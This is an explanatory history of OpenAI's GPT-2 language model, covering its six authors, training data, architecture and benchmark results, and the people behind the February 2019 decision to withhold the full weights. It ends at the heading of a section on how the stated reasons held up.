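# Who built GPT-2, and who decided to withhold it in February 2019

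## The model and the six people who built it

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue almost any opening passage in fluent English for a page or so. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI cited concerns about malicious use and released only a much smaller version. It released the larger versions in stages over the rest of the year. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues that accompanied the announcement, is the main evidence of who built the model. It contains nothing about misuse or the reasons for making only the small model public, so it does not help establish who decided to withhold the full model.

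A language model is a program trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It can also write by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and predicting again. The model contains a great many numbers, called parameters, which start out close to random. During training, a computer runs the model over existing text, compares each prediction with the word that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. The trained values are called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so withholding a model in practice means withholding the file that contains them. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI trained four sizes of GPT-2, and the name used alone means the largest.

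In 2019 researchers normally taught a program to translate or summarise by training it on thousands of worked examples. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 zero-shot, meaning on tasks it had been given no training examples for. They suspected that ordinary web pages already contain such examples. One page in their training text quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum", and a model has to learn a little French to predict such pages well. A large enough model trained on varied enough text might therefore learn many tasks just by learning to predict it.

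### What the byline establishes

The GPT-2 paper lists Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Rewon Child, David Luan, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, in that order, all at OpenAI. Radford and Wu have one asterisk each, and Amodei and Sutskever have two. A footnote explains both marks as "Equal contribution". Child and Luan have no mark. Radford is the contact for correspondence.

In machine learning, the first names on a paper usually belong to the people who did most of the hands-on work and the last names to those who directed it. If the GPT-2 paper follows that convention, Radford and Wu did most of the research, and Amodei and Sutskever shared the supervision, but it doesn't state who did what. The marks show only that Radford and Wu counted as each other's equals, as did Amodei and Sutskever, and not how Radford's share compares with Amodei's. A missing mark doesn't imply a small share either.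 Luan and Child have no marks and didn't sign OpenAI's announcement, as the other four authors did, but it thanked them "for their work on GPT-2". The order within each pair may simply be alphabetical: Radford comes before Wu, Child before Luan and Amodei before Sutskever. Chance alone would produce that one time in eight, so it is weak evidence.

The byline also leaves out Google engineers who helped with the training. Radford and colleagues do not describe the hardware, but in the acknowledgements they thank "all the Googlers who helped us with training infrastructure" and name ten of them, which suggests that OpenAI trained the model on Google's machines. One of the ten, Noam Shazeer, had helped to invent the transformer, the network design GPT-2 uses. (OpenAI hired Shazeer in 2026, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*.) Nothing in the paper suggests that the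 Google engineers shaped the model or had a say in its release.

### The six authors

Of the six, Radford had done the earlier work that led most directly to GPT-2. He dropped out of Olin College, where he and fellow students had founded a startup called Indico, and joined OpenAI as a researcher around 2016. In 2017 he, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the text of Amazon reviews and found that a single unit inside it tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. In 2018 he was first author of the paper on GPT, the "generative pre-trained transformer", and GPT-2 is a larger version of that model. He left OpenAI in December 2024 and became an adviser to the startup Thinking Machines Lab the following spring. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents his latest project, a language model with 13 billion parameters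 that the three trained only on text from 1930 or earlier.

Wu, the other lead researcher, is much less of a public figure. The bibliographic entry *Jeff Wu* lists papers from 2019 to 2025, and many of the later ones concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The entry gives OpenAI as Wu's affiliation, but such listings are often out of date, so this is weak evidence that Wu still works there.

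Amodei oversaw OpenAI's AI safety teams while the company built GPT-2, and became vice president of research later in 2019. He was first author of a 2016 paper on Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system, and a co-author of a 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, and is its chief executive.

Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The podcast Clearer Thinking credits him as co-inventor of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and of sequence-to-sequence learning, a method for turning one string of words into another. The GPT-2 paper opens by describing the success of large datasets and large models, and cites AlexNet, sequence-to-sequence learning and Deep Speech 2 as support. Sutskever or Amodei worked on each of the three. According to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*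 (2025), Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, after the failed attempt to oust its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then founded Safe Superintelligence.

Child, a researcher, worked on the Sparse Transformer, a way of handling long sequences with less computation. It appeared in April 2019, so the work ran alongside GPT-2. A March 2025 copy of Child's personal page also lists GPT-3, a place on the founding team of the startup Inflection AI, and then Microsoft, which hired that team to form Microsoft AI.

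Luan was OpenAI's vice president of engineering "during a lot of their breakthroughs", according to the podcast Unsupervised Learning. He later co-founded and ran Adept, which built AI agents, and then headed Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab. He left Amazon in February 2026 "to cook up something new", GeekWire quoted him as saying. At least five of the six authors have left OpenAI.

### Why the language work and the safety work joined

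In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao offers an explanation for why Amodei, the head of safety research, is named on a paper about a bigger language model. The first GPT had attracted little notice outside the company, Hao writes, but it had led OpenAI to believe that Radford's idea deserved more computing power. Amodei, meanwhile, needed a better test bed for training AI systems from human preferences, which one of his teams had begun doing in 2017. In this method, people pick the better of two samples of a system's behaviour, and the system adjusts to their choices. The team had started with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei wanted to go beyond toy problems, and language was a natural choice because people can use it to express values and argue about them. The first GPT was too weak for this. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that his group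 wanted a language model that people could "give feedback on and interact with", one strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values.

So the two efforts merged. In Hao's account, Radford gathered a larger and more varied dataset while Amodei and other safety researchers trained increasingly large models, aiming for 1.5 billion parameters.

Amodei's remark is first-hand and dates from the year of the release, though as a safety researcher who had just helped to build a powerful model, he had some reason to describe the motive as safety. OpenAI then ran the experiment for which he had said he wanted the model, which supports his account. In September 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, including Wu, Radford and Amodei, published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, in which they trained a version of GPT-2 on people's judgements of its writing. The division of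 labour is less certain. If safety researchers other than the six did some of the training, the GPT-2 paper does not list them as authors, and Hao's outline does not show what Wu, one of the two lead authors, contributed.

### How they made it

The training goal was simple. A language model gives a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces, each one conditional on the pieces before it:

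$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the text and $s_1$ to $s_n$ are its pieces, called tokens. Training raises this probability for texts that people wrote. A description of a task is also text, so the same formula covers a request to translate a sentence, followed by the sentence and its translation. The model therefore needs no special part for translating.

Most of the novelty was in the data. Radford and colleagues found much of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, unintelligible, so they relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to select pages instead. They collected 45 million links by taking every outbound link in a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for approval by other users, on the theory that somebody had found the page interesting, educational or just funny. After extracting the text, removing duplicates and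 leaving out links made after December 2017, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text, which they called WebText. They removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it, and a model trained on the answers would score too well. They also removed pages in languages other than English.

The network closely follows the first GPT. It is a transformer, a stack of layers in which each position in the text can draw on the positions before it. The team doubled the length of text the model can take into account, from 512 tokens to 1,024. They moved layer normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers in a stable range, to the start of each part of a layer, and added another such step at the end of the stack. They also scaled down some of the starting weights so that a deep stack would train properly, and enlarged the vocabulary to 50,257 tokens. The vocabulary is built from single bytes,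 the units in which computers store text, with frequent combinations merged into longer tokens, so the model can handle any string.

One can work out the size from this design. Suppose the network has $L$ layers and a width of $d$, meaning that it represents each token by $d$ numbers. Each layer has four tables of $d \times d$ parameters for drawing on earlier positions and two of $d \times 4d$ for processing each position by itself, which makes $12d^2$. The model also needs $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary and for each of the 1,024 positions. Leaving out some minor terms, the total is

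$$N \approx 12Ld^2 + (50{,}257 + 1{,}024)\,d$$

For the smallest model, this comes to 84.9 million plus 39.4 million parameters, or about 124 million. For the largest, it is 1,474.6 million plus 82.0 million, or about 1.56 billion.

| Layers | Width | Size printed in the paper | Size from the formula | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 768 | 117 million | 124 million | 35.1 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 345 million | 355 million | 15.6 |
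| 36 | 1,280 | 762 million | 773 million | 10.9 |
| 48 | 1,600 | 1,542 million | 1,557 million | 8.6 |

The printed parameter counts are all slightly low. OpenAI later corrected the smallest from 117 million to 124 million, so both figures appear in writing about GPT-2 and refer to the same model. The error probably came from using the first GPT's vocabulary of about 40,500 tokens instead of GPT-2's 50,257. With the smaller vocabulary, the formula gives all four printed sizes to within about a million.

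### What it could and could not do

The last column of the table, perplexity on LAMBADA, best shows the effect of size. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, using passages where a person needs at least 50 tokens of context to get the word right. A perplexity of 8.6 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, about the same as in a choice among 8.6 equally likely words. Even the smallest of the four models easily beat the previous record of 99.8. To check whether the model had seen the passages in training, Radford and colleagues looked for runs of eight words that the test shared with WebText. Removing the overlapping examples raised the perplexity only from 8.6 to 8.7.

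GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity was 42.2 against a record of 21.8. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" attributes this partly to the shuffling of the benchmark's sentences, which destroys the long-range structure that GPT-2 was good at using. All four models were still improving when training stopped, so the largest had not reached the limit of its design and data.

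The model did poorly on most tasks with a right answer. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems that could search through documents answered 30 to 50%. (Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and reported 17 correct answers, but according to a footnote he got 14.) Translating from English to French, it scored 5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which is slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 from French to English, which surprised the researchers because their filter had left only about 10 MB of French in the training data. To get summaries, they added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after a news article. The results barely beat three sentences picked at random from the same article. GPT-2 did best at reading comprehension, scoring 55 on a test where people score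 89. It matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples, but it often used shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document.

OpenAI reported that when GPT-2 wrote freely on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of the attempts gave a reasonable sample. The model also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes wrote of fires burning under water. The paper's appendix prints continuations that the authors did not select for quality. In one, the model continues a history of an American Civil War company and introduces a Captain James J. Dall, born in Virginia "in 1829 during the Revolution". The tone suits a regimental history, but the Revolution had ended about half a century before 1829.

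Radford and colleagues called the model's zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practical applications. They meant tasks like translation and question answering, in which a wrong answer is useless. Filling a website with invented news requires much less accuracy, and GPT-2 already wrote fluently enough to do it.

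## The announcement and its stated reasons

With its announcement on 14 February 2019, OpenAI published the smallest of its four GPT-2 models, the technical paper, and a short program for generating text with the model. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the WebText dataset and the training code. The released model was about a thirteenth the size of the full one. In the announcement, OpenAI mentioned only GPT-2 and "a much smaller version". It described the two models in between only in the paper, and gave no separate reason for withholding them. Radford and colleagues described one of them as equivalent in size to the largest version of BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018.

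Withholding the dataset and training code limited access to GPT-2 less than withholding the weights did, because the paper explains how to choose the web pages and gives the number and width of the layers. A group with enough money and skill could rebuild the rest. Vincent (2019) reported in *OpenAI’s New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*, an article for The Verge, that OpenAI had given several publications temporary access to the full model.

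The paper does not mention misuse, even in its appendix, and the closest it comes to a statement about release is a footnote linking to "preliminary code for downloading and using the small model". Radford and colleagues note that GPT-2 can "write news articles about the discovery of talking unicorns", and they include one in the appendix as a test of how the model handles an unusual opening. OpenAI showed the same story in the announcement, which lists misleading news first among the misuses. OpenAI's public reasons for withholding the model therefore come from the announcement and from what its staff told reporters.

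### Who signed, and who read the drafts

All of the paper's authors except Child and Luan signed the announcement, as did Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage. The last three are not named anywhere in the paper, including its acknowledgements.

Daniela Amodei, whose first name OpenAI misspelled as "Daniella", is Dario Amodei's sister. According to Fortune's *Daniela Amodei*, she joined OpenAI in 2018, first as engineering manager and vice president of people, and later became senior vice president of safety and policy. The encyclopedia entry *Daniela Amodei* says she managed the team during GPT-2's development. The entry is weak evidence, but its claim fits her job as an engineering manager. If the claim is true, she was more closely involved in building the model than the paper's byline suggests.

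Clark was OpenAI's policy director. Ten months earlier, when he appeared before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, he gave his title as strategy and communications director in Clark (2018), *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*. Brundage, who worked with him, writes on his personal site that he joined OpenAI in 2018 as a research scientist on the policy team and later became head of policy research. He was also first author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by OpenAI and several academic groups. Vincent noted that the report had predicted technology of this kind.

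OpenAI thanked eleven people for comments on drafts of the announcement. Greg Brockman, John Schulman and Nick Cammarata worked at OpenAI, and Tasha McCauley sat on its board. The rest were outsiders: the investor Kai-Fu Lee, the law professors Rebecca Crootof and Ryan Calo, the AI governance researchers Jeffrey Ding, Brian Tse and Allan Dafoe, and Sam Bowman, who studied language models at New York University. Only Bowman was also thanked for comments on the paper. OpenAI evidently handled the two texts separately and showed the announcement to more people who knew about law and policy.

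A signature on a company post shows that someone helped to write it or was willing to stand behind it. It does not show who made the decision, since people sign decisions they argued against and executives approve decisions without signing. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout the announcement and did not describe a meeting, a vote or a person with the final word. On 11 March, less than four weeks later, OpenAI (2019) listed eight board members: Brockman, Sutskever, Sam Altman and five people from outside the company, including McCauley. Only Sutskever had signed the announcement. Brockman and McCauley had commented on drafts, so at least three of the eight probably knew of the plan in advance. The announcement does not mention Altman, but that is not evidence that he had no say.

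The signatures probably show who worked on the text. OpenAI's May 2019 update to the same page listed a different set of names, including Luan but not Sutskever or either Amodei. The Next Web, a technology news site, attributed the original passage about the release to Clark alone and reported that he had also emailed it to journalists. Clark may well have written it, though reporters often credit a joint text to the person who sent it to them.

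### The argument

OpenAI first described how such models might be useful, such as by helping people write, translating and improving speech recognition. It then listed four misuses: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or similar information). It added that there might be others it could not yet anticipate.

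People could already do all of this by hand. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), "You don't need AI to create fake news". But OpenAI argued that GPT-2, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, showed that fake content and disinformation campaigns were getting cheaper.

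OpenAI gave no figures. Its most concrete example was training GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews so that it could write a review with a chosen star rating and product category. But OpenAI's success rate allows a rough estimate. If half of all attempts on a familiar subject give a reasonable text, a propagandist needs two attempts per usable article on average, and somebody still has to read both and throw one away. That is much quicker than writing an article. However, the unicorn story was the best of ten attempts, and the model would save less time on technical or obscure subjects, where OpenAI admitted that it could perform poorly.

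OpenAI then appealed to its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. It quoted a prediction that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The announcement left out the opening words of the Charter's sentence, "Today this includes publishing most of our AI research, but". The omission does not distort the meaning, but it removes the reminder that publishing was the rule and GPT-2 an exception. The passage is only a forecast and gives no test for deciding which research to hold back. It shows that OpenAI had warned that it might one day withhold research, but not that GPT-2 was the right place to start. OpenAI wrote only that the work was "potentially" an early case of such concerns.

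OpenAI then compared its situation with biotechnology and cybersecurity, fields that had long debated how to publish work with a clear potential for misuse. It called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for the practice of reporting a software flaw privately to the program's maker and going public once the maker has had time to fix it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because no equivalent of a software patch can protect the public from convincing prose. OpenAI's alternatives were vaguer. It wanted better technical and non-technical countermeasures and a public more sceptical of what it read online, and it suggested in a footnote that politicians consider penalties for misuse.

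OpenAI also admitted that others could reproduce the model and publish it. It believed that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. This argument had some merit, because the training had taken computing power and data that many less wealthy research organisations could not afford, according to Axios' *Text is the next horizon for deepfakes* (2019). But the argument depends heavily on how long the delay would last, which OpenAI did not estimate. A few weeks would hardly be enough to organise a discussion, let alone build countermeasures. OpenAI did not propose to restrict the research itself. It wrote that the methods behind GPT-2 were so central to the field that nobody could control such work without slowing down AI as a whole.

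Finally, OpenAI called on governments to monitor the spread and social effects of AI and to measure the progress of its capabilities, so that laboratories would have better evidence for decisions like this one. The idea predated GPT-2, as measurement and forecasting had been one of the three main subjects of Clark's testimony to Congress. OpenAI also promised to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, but not to release anything by then. It kept that promise in a follow-up post.

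### If the model proved harmless

In the announcement, OpenAI claims that people might use GPT-2 to do serious harm. It also claims that AI researchers will eventually have to decide what not to publish, and should practise before much depends on those decisions. This second claim is about publication norms, a field's shared expectations about what to publish, when and to whom.

Evidence that GPT-2 is harmless would refute the claim about danger but not the claim about norms, which concerns later models. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, took roughly this position in a later MIT Technology Review article. Huyen thought that releasing GPT-2 in stages had not been particularly useful, because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

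However, the claim about norms does not by itself justify withholding GPT-2, because OpenAI could have argued for new norms in an essay and published the model anyway. Withholding the model was justified only if there was at least some chance that it would do harm. The public may also be slower to believe the next alarm if it mistakes a rehearsal for a real one. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and candidly wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", but it did not name any result that would have counted against the decision.

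OpenAI probably meant roughly that nobody knew whether GPT-2 was harmful, so it made sense to wait, which is a more modest claim than that the model was dangerous. The announcement's wording supports this reading. In giving its reasons for withholding the model, OpenAI refers to "malicious applications of the technology" and to "large language models", not to anything it had found GPT-2 in particular to do. The Next Web likewise reported that OpenAI did not know the model to be dangerous but was not completely sure that it wasn't, and that it was more concerned about text generators in general.

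On this version, the decision to withhold GPT-2 could have been reasonable even if the model later proved harmless. The best argument for it is that OpenAI could publish the weights later but could never take them back. Oddly, OpenAI did not make that argument in the announcement. The disagreement over the burden of proof was still going in March 2025, when Brundage accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about the launch. According to Fortune (2025), he complained that a new company post on safety subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

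In his 2019 interviews, Clark placed most of the danger in the future. He told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had "quickly discovered" how easy it was to generate malicious-looking content with the program, but he expected the technology to need "one or two years" to mature before people could use it for disinformation or propaganda. He also urged Axios to consider what such systems might be able to do "in several years". Those forecasts are a good reason to start a discussion early, but a weaker reason to withhold a model that had not yet reached that point. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay in which Clark returned to the decision and drew the lesson that one can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right.

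### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from press coverage of GPT-2, not from OpenAI, and it spread within days. The word "dangerous" does not occur in OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. Their articles appeared together on 14 February, and The Next Web described many of them as being about an AI so dangerous that OpenAI couldn't release it. Some of that day's coverage was more careful. MIT Technology Review ran a headline about a risk of mass-producing fake news. Vincent quoted Clark's "hypothesis" that the world might be better and safer if people talked about "[these dangers]" before they arrived, but Vincent had added the bracketed words himself.

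By the next day, The Independent had printed the full phrase and attributed it to OpenAI. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) repeated the attribution in its opening sentence, but none of its quotations from OpenAI contain the phrase or anything as definite. The technology site TechCrunch published its own story on 17 February. Its headline, which Bailey recorded in *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It’s Considered too Dangerous*, did not specify who considered the generator too dangerous.

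OpenAI had shown off a model, declined to release it and cited the risk of misuse, and most people would have summarized that much as the headlines did. The headlines left out OpenAI's doubts about whether it was doing the right thing. The Next Web blamed journalists for their headlines, but it blamed OpenAI first, for sending reporters an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general.

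## Who argued for withholding the model inside OpenAI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report on how people might deliberately use AI to do harm, raised the possibility of withholding AI research. Brundage, Clark and Dario Amodei were among its 26 authors, and they signed the GPT-2 announcement a year later. Dafoe and Crootof, who commented on drafts of the announcement from outside OpenAI, also co-wrote the report.

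The report pointed out that AI researchers often publish their code along with their papers, and that others reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. This openness also helps attackers. The report therefore asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons. It left the question open, called for debate, and warned that limiting the spread of a development would probably be difficult even where it was desirable.

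*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, connects that question to GPT-2. One of the report's authors, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" on publication norms and that doing something about them is harder. According to Shevlane, OpenAI was the only prominent laboratory arguing publicly in 2018 that it would have to publish less. Brundage, Clark and Amodei helped to write the report, so they had considered the question before they had a model to apply it to, though this doesn't prove that any of them wanted to withhold GPT-2 in particular.

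### Shevlane's interviews

Shevlane's thesis contains the most detailed account of the discussion inside OpenAI. Between 2019 and 2021 he held 42 interviews with 37 people, mainly AI researchers at universities and companies, but also members of OpenAI's policy team. He gave most of them pseudonyms, although many had agreed to be named. His main source on GPT-2 is "Cameron", a senior member of OpenAI. Another source, "Robin", worked on the policy team.

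He also quotes OpenAI staff without giving them even a pseudonym, and they could be Cameron and Robin again. The account may rest on as few as two people, and most of it comes from Cameron. Cameron was speaking in 2020, after the outcome of the release was known, and people tend to remember their past reasoning as tidier than it was. The interview is first-hand evidence of Cameron's own actions and thinking, but only second-hand evidence of what colleagues thought and did.

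Shevlane was studying the research field as a whole. He wrote that he did not have unfettered access to OpenAI's internal workings and paid little attention to its internal politics. He was fairly close to the people involved, having written a paper with Dafoe. He had finished a draft of the thesis before he joined DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, in April 2022.

### From the first trials to the announcement

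Cameron said that almost every release decision at OpenAI starts with many staff trying out what the company has built. During 2018 they tried GPT-2 and began to ask each other whether to worry about "deep fakes for text" (deepfakes are realistic fake videos or images). Most people, including Cameron, were confused at first, but the samples worried many of them.

Cameron remembered being told "don't release this before the midterms", the US congressional elections of November 2018. Another interviewee from OpenAI recalled that people were thinking about politics because misinformation had spread on Facebook around the elections of 2016 and 2018, and GPT-2 wrote stories about things that had never happened. The request to wait until after the midterms is the earliest known argument inside OpenAI for holding the model back, but it was only an argument for a delay until a fixed date. Cameron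 didn't say who made it, or whether anyone had planned a release by then.

The worry grew as training went on and the model improved. Around December or January, Cameron used GPT-2 on a laptop in an airport to generate fake news about Brexit and Theresa May, then the British prime minister, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted the results on the company's internal chat and said which attempt had produced each one, so that colleagues could see that they weren't rare successes. Cameron said that the samples alarmed people much more than before, and that this had not been the intention.

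However, Brexit and Miley Cyrus were among the subjects GPT-2 wrote about best, so Cameron had picked favourable subjects even without picking the best attempts. Colleagues who judged GPT-2 by those samples would have overestimated how well it wrote about most other things, though a propagandist would probably choose much the same subjects.

On 29 January 2019, the Google researchers Zhilin Yang and Quoc Le published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a network design related to GPT-2's. They listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting potential applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that Google was working on the same ability and would not release it with any special caution. Cameron remembered thinking, "We should try and frame this." OpenAI announced GPT-2 sixteen days after the post, which came too late to have started the discussion but may well have hurried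 the announcement.

If Google was about to publish a comparable model, withholding GPT-2 would not protect the public for long, but it would give OpenAI the chance to influence how people talked about such models if it spoke first. Cameron's remark therefore suggests that by late January OpenAI was thinking at least as much about the precedent as about the harm GPT-2 itself might do.

Cameron said OpenAI wanted to withhold the model because of possible misuse, but also as "a symbolic thing", a way of doing something different from the default. Robin separately told Shevlane there was "some symbolism" in the decision. Cameron reasoned that AI was progressing quickly and that norms take time to change. If researchers didn't start at a point "when it will seem like a big joke", they would not be ready in five years, when it mattered. Cameron also said OpenAI had expected a bad reaction.

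This motive was already public, but OpenAI's announcement had led with malicious use, whereas Cameron gave the two reasons together. The interviews also add the elections and Google's post as considerations, which the announcement did not give as reasons. Clark had described a quick discovery, but Cameron said the alarm built up over months and the first response was mostly uncertainty.

Another option was to release the weights under a licence that forbade misuse. Robin said in 2021 that OpenAI had considered such licences for its models, but that nobody could enforce them everywhere, for example against authoritarian governments. Robin did not say whether OpenAI considered this before February 2019. OpenAI did add a sentence to the standard licence for the small GPT-2, asking people to use the model responsibly and to state clearly that it had written their text. Shevlane knew of no attempt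 to enforce that request.

### What the named people said

In April 2026, The Economist reported that Dario Amodei had insisted that the world needed time to prepare. This is the most direct claim that a particular person argued for withholding GPT-2. However, it is not first-hand evidence, and it appeared seven years after the decision, when Amodei was running Anthropic, which is known for its emphasis on safety.

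In *The Next Word*, an article for The New Yorker, Seabrook (2019) quotes Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, on why the company had withheld the full version. Amodei said that a piece of writing had until then been "like a certificate that a human was involved in it", but no longer was. This worry is broader than the misuses listed in the announcement, because readers would lose a reason to trust any text, including honest ones, once they knew that programs like GPT-2 were in wide use.

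Seabrook tested something close to this. He had GPT-2 continue a paragraph by the psychologist Steven Pinker and asked people to find where the machine's text began. Almost everyone failed, including Amodei. But GPT-2 had written only two sentences, and OpenAI had trained this copy further on The New Yorker's archive. Seabrook found that GPT-2's prose drifted into gibberish over longer stretches. The test supports Amodei's point much better for a short comment or review than for an article.

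In Hao's account, Amodei argued after GPT-2 that OpenAI should build a far larger model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, and Altman agreed. If Hao is right, Amodei thought delaying release made rapid development acceptable.

**Jack Clark** defended the decision in public more often than anyone else. He told Vincent that somebody would eventually use synthetic text, images, audio or video to "break an information state", by which he meant flooding the internet with so much coherent nonsense that real people could no longer hold real conversations. He told MIT Technology Review, "We're trying to get ahead of this".

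Clark was just as frank about using the press. In *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode from the day of the announcement, he compared OpenAI to a lawn mower company whose product sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most manufacturers would not open their publicity with the leak, he said, but OpenAI more or less had. It knew that journalists thought the harms of AI got too little coverage and hoped that giving them a story about those harms would lead to a better discussion, so it deliberately made ethics prominent in its email to reporters. All of this is first-hand evidence that Clark supported the decision and helped plan its presentation, but it doesn't show what he argued before OpenAI decided.

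In the same episode, Miles Brundage said that other researchers had held back results, models and code before. He thought OpenAI's decision was new because OpenAI had made it explicitly over misuse, and had said so in order to start a debate. In his words, OpenAI was trying to establish "an explicit norm at AI Labs". He said he was also cautious because a system like GPT-2 is easy to copy once trained and can write far faster than people can.

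Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, writes that Brundage was closely involved in the discussions about how to release GPT-2. This is a reported claim, but it is consistent with his job and his signature. Brundage's dispute with OpenAI in 2025 was partly about why the company had been cautious with GPT-2. OpenAI said it had assumed that artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at all mental tasks, would arrive in a sudden leap. On that assumption, a laboratory could only practise by treating weaker systems with more caution than they seemed to need. Brundage replied that "none of it" had rested on such an assumption.

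His comments from 2019 support him. On the day of the announcement, he told 80,000 Hours that it was out of date to think AI wouldn't matter much until it suddenly mattered enormously, and that the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". His colleagues may have thought differently. Cameron's account supports OpenAI's 2025 claim that the decision was partly practice, but Cameron justified the practice by rapid progress, which need not involve a sudden leap.

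**Amanda Askell**, a philosopher on OpenAI's policy team, did not sign the announcement, but she appeared on the podcast with Clark and Brundage. She described the decision as a matter of honesty: "we don't feel comfortable releasing the model, but we're telling you that". People could then see roughly how OpenAI had reached its decision, even if they disagreed with it. This is first-hand evidence that she supported the decision, but it is unknown whether she had pressed for it beforehand.

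The only evidence of the views of **Ilya Sutskever, Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu** on withholding the model is their signatures on the announcement. In their interviews about GPT-2, they talked about other things. Sutskever told Seabrook that the model would do amazing things if given enough data and computing power, and compared the work to alchemy. Radford told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that the model performs better the more context it has. Wu joked to Vincent that Reddit's users had done all the work by choosing the web pages.

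There is not even a signature linking **David Luan** to the argument for withholding the model. He told Vincent that he and his colleagues had asked GPT-2 to argue that recycling is bad for the world, a position they disagreed with, and that the essay could have got a good score on the SAT, the American college entrance test. (Amodei added that this happened only a small fraction of the time.) Luan said that the next step was to give the model more data, and that the team was interested in the result and "maybe a little scared". His remark was about where the research was heading and doesn't show what he thought about releasing GPT-2.

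Greg Brockman's view of the original decision to withhold the model is not known, and neither is Daniela Amodei's. Brockman had commented on drafts of the announcement. Later in 2019 he offered to train the full model on The New Yorker's archive for Seabrook's article, and OpenAI then let Seabrook use the result remotely. Brockman was evidently willing to give selected outsiders access while the weights remained private.

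### Who had the final say

Cameron, Clark, Brundage and Askell all said "we" when they explained the decision, and none of the accounts above names a person who made it. Cameron's description of how OpenAI reaches release decisions covers only the beginning, when staff try out the model. It explains how the worry spread through the company, but not who could have overruled the people who were worried.

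The obvious candidates are the people who ran OpenAI. In its post of 11 March 2019, OpenAI listed Altman as chief executive, Brockman as chairman and chief technology officer, and Sutskever as chief scientist. Altman was still president of Y Combinator, an investor in startups, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, so Brockman and Sutskever may have handled more of the daily business in February than the March titles suggest. Judging by job titles, Dario Amodei and Clark would have made recommendations and one or more of these three would have approved them, if OpenAI followed an ordinary chain of command.

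Amodei may have had more power over GPT-2 than his title implies. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises reporting by Keach Hagey, a biographer of Altman, on a dispute over control of the language-model projects in 2018 and 2019. Amodei apparently tried to minimise Brockman's influence over the work. If he succeeded, his opinion on the release probably counted for more than Brockman's. But this account is second-hand, and The Decoder does not connect the dispute with the decision to withhold the model.

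These accounts also do not describe any colleague who wanted to release the full model. That is weak evidence that everybody agreed, because Cameron, Robin and the three podcast guests either took part in the decision or defended it, and Shevlane did not set out to find staff who had opposed it.

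## How the reasons held up after the announcement

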